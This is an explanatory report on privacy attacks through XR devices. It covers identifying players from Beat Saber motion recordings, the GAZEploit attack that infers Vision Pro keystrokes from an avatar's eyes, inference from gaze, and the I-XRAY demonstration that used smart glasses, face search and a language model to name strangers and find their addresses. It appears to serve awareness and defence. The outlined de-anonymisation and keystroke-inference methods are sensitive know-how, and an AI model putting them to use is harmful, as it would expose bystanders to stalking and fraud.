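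The researchers turned 50 characteristics into two-way choices, such as "never married" against everyone else. For measurements like height, they usually left out people in the middle and separated only the clearly tall from the clearly short, which left 191 players in the height test. They trained a separate neural network for each characteristic on the first 1,024 readings of each recording (7 to 17 seconds of play, depending on the headset). They tested each network on players who were not in its training data, averaging its answers over up to 100 recordings per player. The two groups in each choice were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

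| Characteristic | Players sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Country | 81.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Marital status | 73.3% |
| Ethnicity | 70.0% |
| Income | 68.8% |
| Substance use | 64.0% |
| Any mental disability | 63.0% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Any physical disability | 62.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |
| Past COVID infection | 55.0% |

Predictions were better than chance for 41 of the 50 characteristics at the usual 5% threshold. Two or three of 50 would pass by luck, so most of the 41 are probably real effects. Past COVID infection was among the nine that did not pass.

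A real effect can still be useless for judging one person. Suppose that one player in ten has a physical disability and that the network is equally accurate for players with and without one. Among 1,000 players, it would correctly flag 62 of the 100 with a disability and wrongly flag 342 of the 900 without, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. An advertiser might accept that error rate, but a fraudster who opened a message with sympathy for the recipient's disability would usually be wrong.

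Some of the results may also be indirect. Nair and colleagues point out that employment and marital status correlate with age, which does show in movement, so the network may have detected only age. The networks could also identify a player's type of headset 76.7% of the time, and an expensive headset might indicate income. The answers were self-reported, more than 80% of respondents were male, and every recording came from one game.

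### Other games and other days

Research on motion privacy has grown quickly since then. Of the 134 papers in the survey by Ibragimov and colleagues, 100 appeared after August 2022. Identifying people is still its main focus. Head movement appears in 40 of the 62 papers on attacks. Hand and eye movements, which can also identify people, each appear in 28.

Most of these experiments train and test on the same activity. Beat Saber is an extreme case because everybody stands in one place and repeats the same few movements in response to the same blocks. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 232 numbers make sense only in that game and that the result might not carry over to other games.

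In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 people using five applications for 10 to 15 minutes each. The applications were two rhythm games, including Beat Saber, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. Their model converts 15 seconds of movement into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people. To identify someone, the software finds the closest match among stored recordings of known people. The researchers trained the model on 23 people, tuned it on 9 and tested it on the remaining 17. Because the model is designed to work on people outside its training data, an attacker could use one like it on new targets without retraining it.

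The model identified people correctly 83.1% of the time when the stored and new recordings came from the same application, and 18.0% of the time when they came from different ones. Guessing among the 17 people would be right nearly 6% of the time. With ten minutes of movement, accuracy rose to 100% within the same application but only to 30.8% across applications. The two shooting games were an exception, with cross-application accuracy above 50%, probably because people move in similar ways in both.

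(A higher figure is in circulation. Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, give 78.5% as the cross-application accuracy in this experiment. That number comes from a test in which the stored recordings included the same application as the new one.)

The 18.0% figure may be too low. Of the 49 participants, 38 had never played a VR game, and inexperienced players were harder to identify in the Beat Saber study. The software also discarded the headset's position in the room, which removed the wearer's height. But keeping height does not seem to make the method work well across games. Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, kept it in an experiment where 60 people each played two of four commercial games. Within a single game, their best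 movement-only models identified between 79% and 99.7% of test samples, with 30 candidates. Across games, no model reached 30%. Height could hardly have helped for one pair of games, because players sat down to drive a virtual forklift.

Baldoni and colleagues also tried to identify players without movement data, using the size and number of data packets passing between each headset and the computer running the game. They scored above 80% in all four games. Encryption hides a packet's contents but usually not its size, so someone watching the network could attempt the same thing. They would first need several minutes of traffic from the same person playing the same game.

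The evidence on whether identification stays accurate over time is more mixed. The Beat Saber recordings cover less than a year, and testing on different days reduced accuracy only slightly. Frizzo and colleagues trained on one day's recordings of 71 people playing the adventure game Half-Life: Alyx and tested on another day's. Recognition improved as the test recordings got longer, and Wang lists a best result of 90% for an earlier study of the same players. Over longer periods, the models become less accurate. Baldoni and colleagues cite a study by Liebers and colleagues that followed 15 players for eight weeks, in which a model trained on the first session scored 38% lower on the fourth. Regular retraining made the results more stable, and a company that receives new recordings every day can retrain as often as it likes.

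If a neural network can tell from movement data which headset someone owns, the 94.33% may also partly reflect differences between headsets rather than between people. A player who buys a new headset might then be harder to recognise. The Beat Saber study mentions people with several devices as a source of error but does not measure the effect.

The classification task was also easier than a real attack would be, because every player to be identified was already on the classifier's list. Schach and colleagues point out that a classifier of this kind has no "unknown" output, so it matches a stranger's movements to someone on its list anyway. In the opening round, most of the ten models were processing movements from a player who was not on their lists, and the models that were wrong usually gave lower probabilities. A probability cut-off could perhaps filter out many strangers, but the study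 did not test one.

Nair and colleagues describe movement as an identifier on a par with faces and fingerprints. That is defensible within Beat Saber, but the cross-game experiments show that recognition accuracy falls sharply when people change activity, whereas a fingerprint stays the same. Schach and colleagues called the privacy threat "moderate at best" in 2025. In the published version of 2026, they judged the present risk limited but likely to grow quickly as models get better at generalising.

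### The recordings as training data

The leaderboard files have since become a general research resource. Nair, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)*, released 4,717,215 recordings from 105,852 people. Most come from BeatLeader and a rival leaderboard, ScoreSaber, and the rest from Tilt Brush, a VR painting program. This is the 105,000-person collection that Ibragimov and colleagues cite. Access is automatic for anyone who accepts the terms, which forbid commercial use and attempts to identify the players.

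Nair and colleagues suggest using the collection to train generative models that produce natural human movement. When it was released, its only known uses were three privacy studies by the same group, but their suggestion is a clear example of how data from a headset's sensors could end up in a generative model's training set.

The researchers removed names and account numbers before releasing the files, but this offers limited protection while the original recordings remain on the leaderboards under the players' profiles. The conversion to a new file format lost no precision, so anyone willing to break the terms could look for the identical recording on the public site without analysing anyone's movements.

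Wang's experiment offers limited evidence of how much artificial movement data retains from the people it is based on. Wang made 100 artificial recordings by averaging the movements of pairs of real people, a much cruder method than training a generative model. The artificial people mostly passed as new people but slightly resembled their sources. A classifier mistook them for one of their two contributors in 1.5% to 6.9% of cases, and for somebody unrelated typically in fewer than 1.5%.

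### Linking two accounts

Attackers may find movement data most useful for showing that two accounts belong to the same person. Ibragimov and Ragan note that a new username and avatar do not protect someone whose movements stay the same. In the leaked-password attack that Ibragimov and colleagues describe, the attacker uses such matches to find the victim's other accounts.

This attack can tolerate a lot of error because a wrong match leads to only one failed login. A shortlist is therefore enough, and in the Beat Saber study the right player was among the top three candidates 97.25% of the time. Some of the study's errors may have been correct matches. The researchers counted a player with two accounts as two people, so they scored a match to the player's other account as a mistake.

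The attack works only if the attacker has recordings from both accounts, preferably from the same game, and the victim has reused the password. If both accounts use the same email address, the attacker can try the leaked password on the second account without any movement data. Matching movements therefore helps only when the accounts have different names and email addresses. The survey presents the scenario as a hypothetical example and reports no case of it.

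Linking recordings could also help someone write a convincing message. Suppose a man plays Beat Saber under his real name and visits a support group in social VR under an invented one. Matching a recording of his avatar in the group to his leaderboard files would attach his name to what he said there. Present methods would struggle to do this because the two recordings come from different activities. In the experiment by Schach and colleagues, ten minutes of movement from a different application put the right person among the top three of 17 candidates 56.0% of the time. An attacker searching through tens of thousands of leaderboard players would do far worse.

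## What eye tracking gives away: the Apple Vision Pro typing attack

Some headsets use eye movements as controls, so these movements can reveal information more directly than a Beat Saber player's movements, which identify her only after a trained classifier has analyzed them. An Apple Vision Pro user can type by looking at each key of a virtual keyboard and pinching finger and thumb together. Anyone who knows where the user is looking can work out what they are typing.

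Apple keeps gaze data from apps because of risks like this, but *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2024) showed that the data was still leaking through the virtual face that the headset displays in video calls.

### How an eye tracker works

Software finds the pupil in each image from a headset's infrared eye cameras, measures its width and how far the eyelids are open, and estimates which way the eye points.

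That estimate needs a correction. The optical axis, the line through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil, points a few degrees away from what a person is looking at, because the fovea (the small patch of the retina with the sharpest vision) sits slightly off-centre. The line from the fovea to the object is called the visual axis. The angle between the two axes differs from person to person, so a new wearer looks at a few dots in known positions and the headset calculates her correction.

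Software then sorts the readings into events such as fixations, saccades and blinks. In a fixation, the gaze direction hardly changes for a moment because the eye is resting on something. A saccade is a sudden large change as the eye jumps to the next fixation. A slow, steady change means the eye is following a moving object. The order of fixations shows what someone looked at first, returned to and skipped. Pupil size is harder to interpret because pupils widen with mental effort and arousal but also in dim light.

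*EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that VR eye trackers are typically accurate to two or three degrees. At arm's length, that is an error of two or three centimetres, small enough to tell which large button someone is looking at.

On the Vision Pro, an app learns only which item the wearer selected. Tech Policy Press pointed out that this restriction was not the industry standard.

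### Reading a keyboard through an avatar

A headset covers part of the wearer's face, so in video calls the Vision Pro shows a Persona, an animated likeness that copies the wearer's expressions. The headset's eye tracker controls the Persona's eyes. Apps and websites can use the Persona as they would video from an ordinary camera. Apple withheld the gaze readings from apps but let them broadcast the Persona, whose eyes followed the wearer's gaze.

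Suppose a wearer signs in to her email during a Zoom call. The other participants can't see her browser or keyboard, but they can see her Persona's eyes move from key to key. A recording of the call contains all the data the attack needs.

The attack has four steps. Software first uses the video to estimate where the Persona's eyes point and how open they are. A neural network trained on other people's recordings then identifies the periods of typing. Within those periods, the software finds the moments when the gaze settles on a key. Finally, it matches those moments to a keyboard layout and ranks the most likely keys. The attacker doesn't need to know where the wearer has placed the keyboard or how fast they type.

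Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 30 people. In the first experiment, 23 people each wore a Vision Pro in a Zoom meeting for about 16 minutes. They signed in to a test Google account, sent messages and changed the headset's passcode. They also watched a video, chatted and played a fruit-slicing game, because a real attacker would have to find the typing among other activities. In the second experiment, 15 people, eight of them from the first group, typed 15 sentences each.

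The software told typing from other activities about 98% of the time. Within the typing, it found 12,428 of 12,839 key selections and reported another 2,039 that had not happened. Its success in naming the keys depended on what people were typing:

| What people typed | First guess right | Right key among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
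| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes (six digits) | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These percentages apply to single characters, and the passwords averaged just over 12 characters. If errors were independent, every character in a 12-character password would be among its top five guesses about 4% of the time (0.77¹²). Errors probably cluster in particular people, so the true figure may be higher.

Wang and colleagues calculate that five candidates for each of 12 characters leave about 240 million possible passwords, few enough for a very old computer to try within hours. But this works only if the right password is among them. The attacker would also need a stolen copy of the website's password file to test them against, since most login pages block people after a few wrong attempts.

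Passcodes are a more realistic target. The software recovered 8.3% of them on the first attempt, 16.6% within four attempts and 25.0% within 32. The sample was small, with only 24 different passcodes, but four blind guesses at a six-digit code would succeed only four times in a million. An attacker needs the headset to use its passcode, so a banking PIN typed during a call would be more useful to someone far away.

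Messages are the most exposed because ordinary words are predictable. In the sentence experiment, the software used a dictionary of 10,000 common words to recover 858 of the 1,575 words, with an average of 4.3 guesses per word. A reader with just over half of the words could often tell what a message was about. Such a dictionary probably handles surnames and place names worst, and those are the words that would help a fraudster most.

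Practice made people more vulnerable, as it did in the Beat Saber study. Character accuracy improved by around 10% over the first few sentences, probably because a practised typist's eyes move more regularly. Frequent users may therefore be more vulnerable than the participants were.

### Apple's fix and the routes it left open

MacRumors' *Apple Fixes Vision Pro Security Flaw That Could Expose What You Typed* (2024) says that Wang and colleagues reported the flaw to Apple in April 2024. Apple's security team reproduced the attack, and the company fixed the flaw in visionOS 1.3, an update to the headset's operating system released on 29 July (Apple, 2024). The update suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. Apple did not mention the flaw in its security notes until 5 September, a week before the research became public.

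INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 5.3 out of 10, or medium (*CVE-2024-40865*, 2024). MacRumors reported that nobody had used the attack outside the research. The attack needs an eye tracker, an avatar that shows the eyes and a keyboard operated by gaze, and in 2024 only the Vision Pro had all three.

Apple could fix the flaw without giving up gaze typing or Personas. It was the right company to do so because the researchers found more than 15 popular apps that exposed their users, and the apps' developers had probably assumed that the Persona was an ordinary camera picture.

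*GAZEleak* (Heo, Lee and Kim, 2026) later tested whether passcodes could be inferred from ordinary video of a headset wearer's head, which turns slightly when the eyes move. The right code was among the first ten guesses for 10 of 18 codes, and the Vision Pro allows ten wrong attempts. But the only test subjects were the three researchers, who knew what the software was looking for, and for one of them no code made the top ten. The result shows that head movement can carry information about a passcode, but not how many other people the attack would work on.

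Maynard and colleagues found a way for an app to estimate gaze without access to the eye tracker. To save computation, many headsets draw in full detail only the spot where the wearer is looking. The headset's workload therefore varies with the wearer's gaze, and apps can measure that workload. On the Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4, the average errors were between 2.9 and 4.4 degrees, not much worse than a typical eye tracker. The researchers did not run the attack on a Vision Pro, although it has both features that the attack relies on. The usual defences, permission prompts and added noise, protect only the official gaze data. The researchers also built detectors that reliably spotted the attack in short samples of performance data.

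### What else gaze reveals

Some claims about what eye data reveals come from tests on recordings from headsets or glasses, and others come from correlations found with laboratory equipment, often in small or carefully selected groups.

Eye movements recorded by a headset can be used to verify a person's identity. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) tested this with Meta's recordings of 9,202 people, made on a headset with an eye tracker as good as the Quest Pro's. Participants followed a jumping dot with their eyes, and the software compared two 20-second recordings to decide whether they came from the same person. With the threshold set to let in one impostor in 50,000, it wrongly rejected the right person 2.4% of the time, within the 3% allowed by an industry standard for logging in.

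Identifying one person among many is harder. Lohr and colleagues estimate that their software would do no better than chance with about 148,000 candidates. They got that number by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data, so it is only a rough guide. The recordings also came from sessions close together, and the researchers expect accuracy to fall over longer gaps.

Much of the recognition came from the personal correction for each eye. With only the visual axis of both eyes, the software rejected the right person 93.1% of the time at the same strict threshold. Adding the optical axis, which indirectly reveals the correction, cut this to 17.7%. The 2.4% came from longer training. An app that receives only where someone is looking therefore has a much weaker identifier than a company that also holds that person's calibration data, which Meta's crash logs may include.

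Software can also infer gender from data meant only to establish identity. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, using the lists of numbers that gaze-recognition models produce for each person. With the better of two models, they inferred gender correctly 65.5% of the time in one set of VR recordings and 65.8% in another, compared with 77.8% for recordings from a laboratory eye tracker. The second VR set contained 55 men and 41 women, so guessing "man" every time would be right 57% of the time. The headset results are too weak for judging an individual.

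An eye tracker measures where someone is looking, but their reason for looking there has to be inferred. Maynard and colleagues describe a virtual lobby whose owner puts up posters about debt relief and records who lingers over them, to target those people with loan advertisements or phishing messages. They reconstructed gaze but did not test that kind of profiling.

The evidence that gaze reveals expertise comes from laboratory experiments that classify people by skill. *From Gaze to Data* (Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that did this from how people looked at dental X-rays, for example. Experts look at an X-ray in a different order from students, but inferring skill this way requires a known image and a known task, which a headset app would have only if its maker had designed such a task.

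The evidence on illness also consists of laboratory correlations. Studies have linked eye movements to neurological disorders, mental effort, personality and emotion. Maynard and colleagues note that all the studies they list on these inferences used non-immersive settings, but argue that the results should carry over to headsets because fixations arise from the same mental processes. That is plausible, but a study that separates diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers does not show how many healthy headset owners the method would wrongly flag as ill.

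### Gaze in training and gaze in conversation

Abdrabou and colleagues, eye-tracking researchers at the Technical University of Munich, worry about generative AI having access to these signals. They distinguish between using gaze to train a model and using it live to change the model's output. Their paper makes an argument and does not include an experiment.

A generative model trained on gaze data may retain information about the people the data came from. Gaze patterns can identify people, so removing names from a training set may not make it anonymous. Abdrabou and colleagues also fear that a model could learn to imitate one person's eye movements well enough to fool a gaze-based login system.

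Researchers have already used gaze data to train models. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures. A large model then wrote step-by-step reasoning guided by where people had looked. The researchers trained a smaller vision-language model on this reasoning, and it answers questions about pictures without an eye tracker.

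Training on gaze improved the model's accuracy only slightly. It answered 65.3% of test questions correctly, against 64.2% for a model trained without gaze, and both reached 68.8% after a further round of training. The gaze-trained model did look at places closer to where people had looked. When the researchers made the training examples follow every fixation, accuracy fell to 55.9%, because human eyes wander and double back in ways that don't help a model. This is mildly reassuring for privacy, since the habits that distinguish one person's gaze from another's may be among the details that developers have reason to discard. Sarch and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and its similarity to human gaze, but these measures don't show how much the model retained about any one participant.

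Their participants sat at a laboratory eye tracker. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), which used sensors closer to those in consumer devices, people steered a robot through a VR headset while the headset's eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers marked those points on the robot's camera images and used 1,200 such recordings to train the model that controls the robot. The people steering were recording data for a research project, not playing at home.

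Developers of language models have a different use for gaze. A reader's eyes may show which of two answers she finds clearer, without her pressing a button. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) proposed adding such signals to the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and used a model to generate the eye-tracking features. According to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), researchers turn to artificial gaze data because recording real people is expensive and raises privacy concerns. If artificial gaze data works well enough, companies will have less reason to collect gaze data from real people.

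Live use affects the wearer even if no model trains on her data. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, gave 36 people Meta's Aria research glasses and asked them to read short texts on subjects such as inflation. Twice a second, the system sent a language model, GPT-4.1, a picture of the scene with a red dot where the reader was looking. The model wrote down the word or object under the dot, then checked the finished list for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant used the result to offer help.

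Readers using the system answered 96.3% of recall questions correctly, compared with 88.9% with an assistant that had only the text, but they did not do significantly better on questions that tested deeper understanding. The system also misinterpreted readers' behavior. One participant complained that it treated passages she had reread as ones she had struggled with, when they were "the parts I understood the best". The researchers ran the analysis only after people finished reading, because in early trials the assistant kept interrupting at bad moments.

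The model's list matters for privacy because raw gaze data is a stream of angles that means little without the scene, and this system turned it into sentences about what a person had looked at and where she seemed confused. The researchers kept the list on laboratory computers and controlled who could read it. A commercial assistant that worked the same way would hold a written record of things the wearer had noticed but never mentioned.

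Other prototypes also use gaze. *GazeSummary* (2026) describes a reading assistant that writes summaries based on which parts of a paper the reader looked at most. *GazeMind* (2026) estimates mental effort from gaze, so that an assistant on smart glasses could hold back notifications or simplify its answers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, lists AiGet, which combines gaze with the wearer's location, profile and past interactions and uses models in the cloud. It also lists GazeNoter, which runs on the Quest Pro and lets wearers pick keywords for their notes by looking at them. Wearers confirm each choice on a ring, so the system acts only on intentional glances.

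Abdrabou and colleagues are more concerned about involuntary glances. People can choose their words when they talk to an assistant, but they have little control over their pupils or what catches their eye. A model that adapts to those reactions could learn which wording holds a user's attention and use more of it without the user noticing. It might also treat attention as approval, so a user who stares at a false statement out of surprise would be shown more statements like it.

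They also list phishing that adapts to how the victim reads, which they rate as a medium risk. An attacker who could see that the victim kept rereading the sender's address could have a model rewrite the message to deal with her doubts. This would require live access to her gaze, so the attack is more likely to come from a malicious app than from an ordinary email. None of the systems described here did this.

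Most smart glasses on sale can't collect eye-tracking data yet. Heo and colleagues note that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have no eye tracker, while its Orion prototype and newer Aria research glasses have cameras facing the eyes.

### Were the harms hypothetical?

In 2022, two years before the Vision Pro went on sale, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that most of the feared harms of eye tracking were hypothetical, while some benefits, such as sharper pictures and longer battery life, were already real. Its *Hypothetical Risks Should Not Get in the Way of the Rollout* urged policymakers to focus on "observed and demonstrable threats" and warned that early restrictions would hold back useful features.

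Some people feared that advertisers would read emotions or sexual interests from users' pupils. ITIF replied that studies of pupils and sexual interest had produced mixed results and that such inferences were unlikely ever to be accurate for individuals, so companies would probably prefer averages over many users. The point about accuracy has held up fairly well, since the evidence on emotion and illness still comes from laboratories, and inferring gender from headset gaze is only moderately better than guessing. But the argument is weaker for advertising than ITIF supposed, because advertisers can make money from guesses that are often wrong.

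GAZEploit involved the theft of typed text, a harm that ITIF had not discussed. By ITIF's own test, the harm was demonstrable, since Wang and colleagues carried out the attack on 30 people and Apple reproduced it. It was not observed, because no victims are known. A policymaker who required harms to be both demonstrable and observed would have had no reason to act even in the summer of 2024, when Apple thought the flaw worth fixing.

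The case also partly supports ITIF's position. Apple removed the danger by hiding the wearer's avatar, or Persona, during typing, and wearers kept eye tracking. A ban on eye tracking would have been a much greater loss to them. But Apple had treated gaze as sensitive from the start, before anyone had demonstrated an attack on the Vision Pro. If it had streamed gaze readings to apps, a malicious app would not have needed a Persona.

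Waiting for observed harm before acting works especially badly for this kind of attack. Anyone could have recorded a public stream that showed a Persona and analysed it at home, and neither the wearer nor Apple could have found out.

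## Putting names to faces seen through smart glasses: the I-XRAY demonstration

Headsets and smart glasses both collect data about faces, but usually those of different people. A headset's inward cameras film the wearer to animate her avatar, while the outward cameras on smart glasses film whoever the wearer is looking at.

Expression tracking and face recognition also use different information from a face. Expression tracking records that a mouth is smiling, regardless of whose it is. Face recognition has to disregard the smile to match a woman laughing at a party with her unsmiling staff photograph. Expression data is sensitive mainly because of what someone might infer from it. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), which the French data protection authority compiled from the positions of its G7 counterparts, mentions glasses whose sensors assess the wearer's stress or mood. Face recognition,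 by contrast, attaches a name to a face, often that of somebody who has never worn the device.

In 2024 two students showed how a face could lead to a name, and the name to a home address.

### How a face becomes a match

Face recognition usually takes four steps. Software finds the faces in a picture, then crops each one. A neural network converts the cropped face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint. Engineers train the network the same way as Schach and colleagues' movement model, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists. The software then compares the faceprint with a stored collection of them and reports a match if the closest is similar enough.

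Faceprints take up little space. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that each faceprint in Meta's unreleased recognition software has 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the faceprints of 1,000 acquaintances would fill about eight megabytes, the size of three phone photos.

How similar two faceprints must be to count as a match depends on the size of the collection being searched. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people's faces once in a million comparisons. If the glasses hold the faceprints of 500 friends, they will mistake about one stranger in 2,000 for a friend. The same software searching 100 million faces from the web would return about 100 wrong people per search. A web search therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or another way to sort the candidates.

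The collection also matters more than the camera. Glasses that hold only friends' faceprints can't name a stranger, however good the picture.

### What the students built

AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, Harvard undergraduates who had co-founded the university's virtual reality club, built a system called I-XRAY. Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024) explain that it combined five existing technologies. Ray-Ban Meta glasses supplied the video. PimEyes, a face search engine, found web pages with pictures of the same face. A language model read the pages for a name, and FastPeopleSearch, a site that compiles public records, supplied a home address, phone number, age and relatives for that name. Another service used the phone number to find two digits of the person's Social Security number.

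I-XRAY used a language model to process the pages that a face search found. A search might turn up a charity's newsletter, a race result and a conference programme, each with several names. Identifying the person means working out which name goes with the face, and whether the runner and the conference speaker are the same person. Before language models, a person had to take the time to do this. Nguyen and Ardayfio credit the model with making the process fully automatic.

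The two Social Security digits were probably the least useful result, since they leave up to ten million possible numbers. A fraudster could still use them to sound like a bank on the phone.

In the students' video, Ardayfio approaches a woman at Harvard's subway station, greets her by name and suggests that they met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. "Oh, yeah," she says, and gets up to greet him. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, an interview with the students by Henkel and Kremer (2024), reports that the two had never met. The software needed to find just her name and a charity for her to go along with his claim, though she may only have been polite.

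I-XRAY was a demonstration with no measured error rate. Nguyen and Ardayfio write that PimEyes was the most accurate engine they tried on "a wide range of people", but they give no figures and do not count their failures. Errors would also accumulate across steps. If, hypothetically, the face search found the right person 80% of the time, the model then picked the right name 90% of the time, and the address was then right 70% of the time, about half the profiles would be entirely correct. The video shows that the system worked on some people in Boston. It may do badly on people with common names or few pictures online, and the Social Security step works only for Americans.

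I-XRAY also skipped most of the steps by which sensor data enters a training set and then leaks. Nobody trained a model on the woman's picture or stole anything from Meta. The glasses supplied her face, and everything else about her was already on the web or in databases that anyone could query. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a stranger can get personal details without relying on training data, but weak evidence about the dangers of that data.

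### What they held back, and how to opt out

404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* pointed out that large technology companies had declined to release similar technology because of the danger. The students, who wrote their code in four days, also kept it private. They took a month to decide whether to publish the video, and said their purpose was to make people aware of what was already possible.

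Ardayfio told Henkel and Kremer that the people who might misuse such a tool are several orders of magnitude fewer than those who now know about it. The video had more than 20 million views by then. But his comparison leaves out how much harm each person can do. One stalker who gets the idea can do more damage than a thousand warned viewers can prevent, and nobody knows how many viewers went on to protect themselves. Keeping the code private probably gave less protection than it seems to, since two students wrote it in four days. In the students' defense, the services were already public, and PimEyes had reportedly been used to stalk women and girls before I-XRAY existed.

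The students published removal instructions with the video. PimEyes and another face search engine, FaceCheck.id, let people remove themselves from the results for free. FastPeopleSearch and similar sites have opt-out pages. Nguyen and Ardayfio also recommend freezing one's credit and adding a second login step to important accounts, in case a Social Security number has already leaked.

People who remove themselves from face search engines are harder to name from a picture. Those who remove themselves only from address sites can still be named, but their names no longer lead as easily to their home addresses. Privacy experts doubt that anyone can disappear completely from face search results. The students believe it is possible with PimEyes, but concede that other engines without an opt-out could appear. The people in the pictures must also request removal themselves, and most have never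 heard of these sites.

### Meta's own plans

When the I-XRAY video came out, Meta cited the recording light on its glasses. Within months it was discussing its own face recognition feature, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Meta had considered the idea for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical concerns.

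The new version, which Meta called Name Tag internally, would let a wearer identify people and get information about them through the assistant. Meta was considering letting it recognise people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said wearers would not be able to look up just anyone. An internal document from May 2025 proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other matters.

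In April 2026, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined more than 70 organisations in an open letter asking Meta to stop and publicly disavow the plans.

In June, WIRED reported that parts of the system were already on people's phones. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), which summarises the report, says Meta had been adding components to the Meta AI app since January, including three models that found faces, cropped them and turned them into faceprints. The app had more than 50 million downloads. A version from May renamed the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met", but owners of the glasses could not turn it on.

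EFF analyzed the app and confirmed that it contained the code. It also reported that after another researcher manually added a face to the app's database, the glasses detected that face when it came into view. This test is the strongest evidence that Name Tag was more than a plan. Meta's spokesperson called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, and said that nothing had shipped to consumers. Meta had not released a feature that customers could use, but it had shipped the software.

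Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, the day after the report. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denied the timing was related. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that Meta could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that Meta left ten of WIRED's questions unanswered, including whether face data would ever go to its servers. According to EFF, the company also would not say whether it planned to bring Name Tag back.

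For bystanders, the most important detail of the code is that when the software failed to recognise a face, it cropped the picture, indexed it and stored it on the phone for later processing. Even a system that names only friends has to make a faceprint of every passer-by to check whether they are friends, but it could delete strangers' faceprints at once. Keeping their pictures suggests some further use, perhaps to let the wearer add a name after meeting someone. Meta says it is "not building a central face database", which would be some protection if the pictures stayed on the phones. No report indicates that Meta planned to train a model on the pictures.

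Later reports offer hints about Meta's plans. Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project* reported that Meta had licensed recognition software from ROC, a company that earns about 80% of its revenue from government customers. Neither company has commented. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a Meta patent for a system that recognises the guests at a dinner party, films a clip whenever one of them does something and assembles a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weaker evidence than the code.

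The *Times* also reported that Meta was working on "super sensing" glasses, whose cameras and sensors would run continuously to record the wearer's day. Face recognition would be a key feature. For example, the glasses could remind the wearer of a task when she saw a particular colleague. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has questioned whether the light should stay on in this mode. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) noted in July that Meta was testing such glasses while making the light on its existing ones harder to tamper with.

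In September, Meta also announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first glasses without a camera, priced at $349, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

### The case for recognising faces

The best argument for the feature is that it could help blind people. A blind person who walks into a meeting often has to wait for colleagues to speak to know who is there. Mike Buckley, who runs the assistive technology company Be My Eyes, told the *Times* that he had talked with Meta for a year about glasses that recognise faces. He called them "so important and powerful" for people with little or no vision. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, said he would support offering the glasses to people at its conference.

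In a 2025 document, Meta planned to release Name Tag to attendees of a conference for the blind first and to everyone else later, but it did not do so that year. Zuckerberg has commercial reasons to want the feature, which would distinguish Meta's glasses from competitors' and make the assistant more useful.

Helping blind people is a much better argument for the narrower version of Name Tag than for the wider one. Recognising friends and colleagues lets a blind wearer do what sighted people already can, but sighted people can't look at a stranger on a train and learn his name from his Instagram account. Recognising friends also doesn't require the phone to keep pictures of people it failed to recognise.

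Ardayfio suggested a similar use for people with Alzheimer's disease who no longer recognise relatives. This would also need only a small collection of faces. Nguyen suggested that emergency workers could match an unidentified patient to medical records, but this use is harder to limit because it works only if the collection includes nearly everyone.

### How much is new

Nguyen and Ardayfio write that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well as the glasses, and that I-XRAY would be just as dangerous if smart glasses didn't exist. They chose Meta's glasses because the frames look almost like ordinary ones, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*. EFF reports that US immigration agents already use a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones.

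The glasses change little for a patient stalker, who can photograph a woman from across a café and run the search at home. They matter more to a con man on a station platform, who needs her name before her train comes and can't stand there reading search results. Henkel and Kremer write that the system could identify people in seconds, but nobody has published timings.

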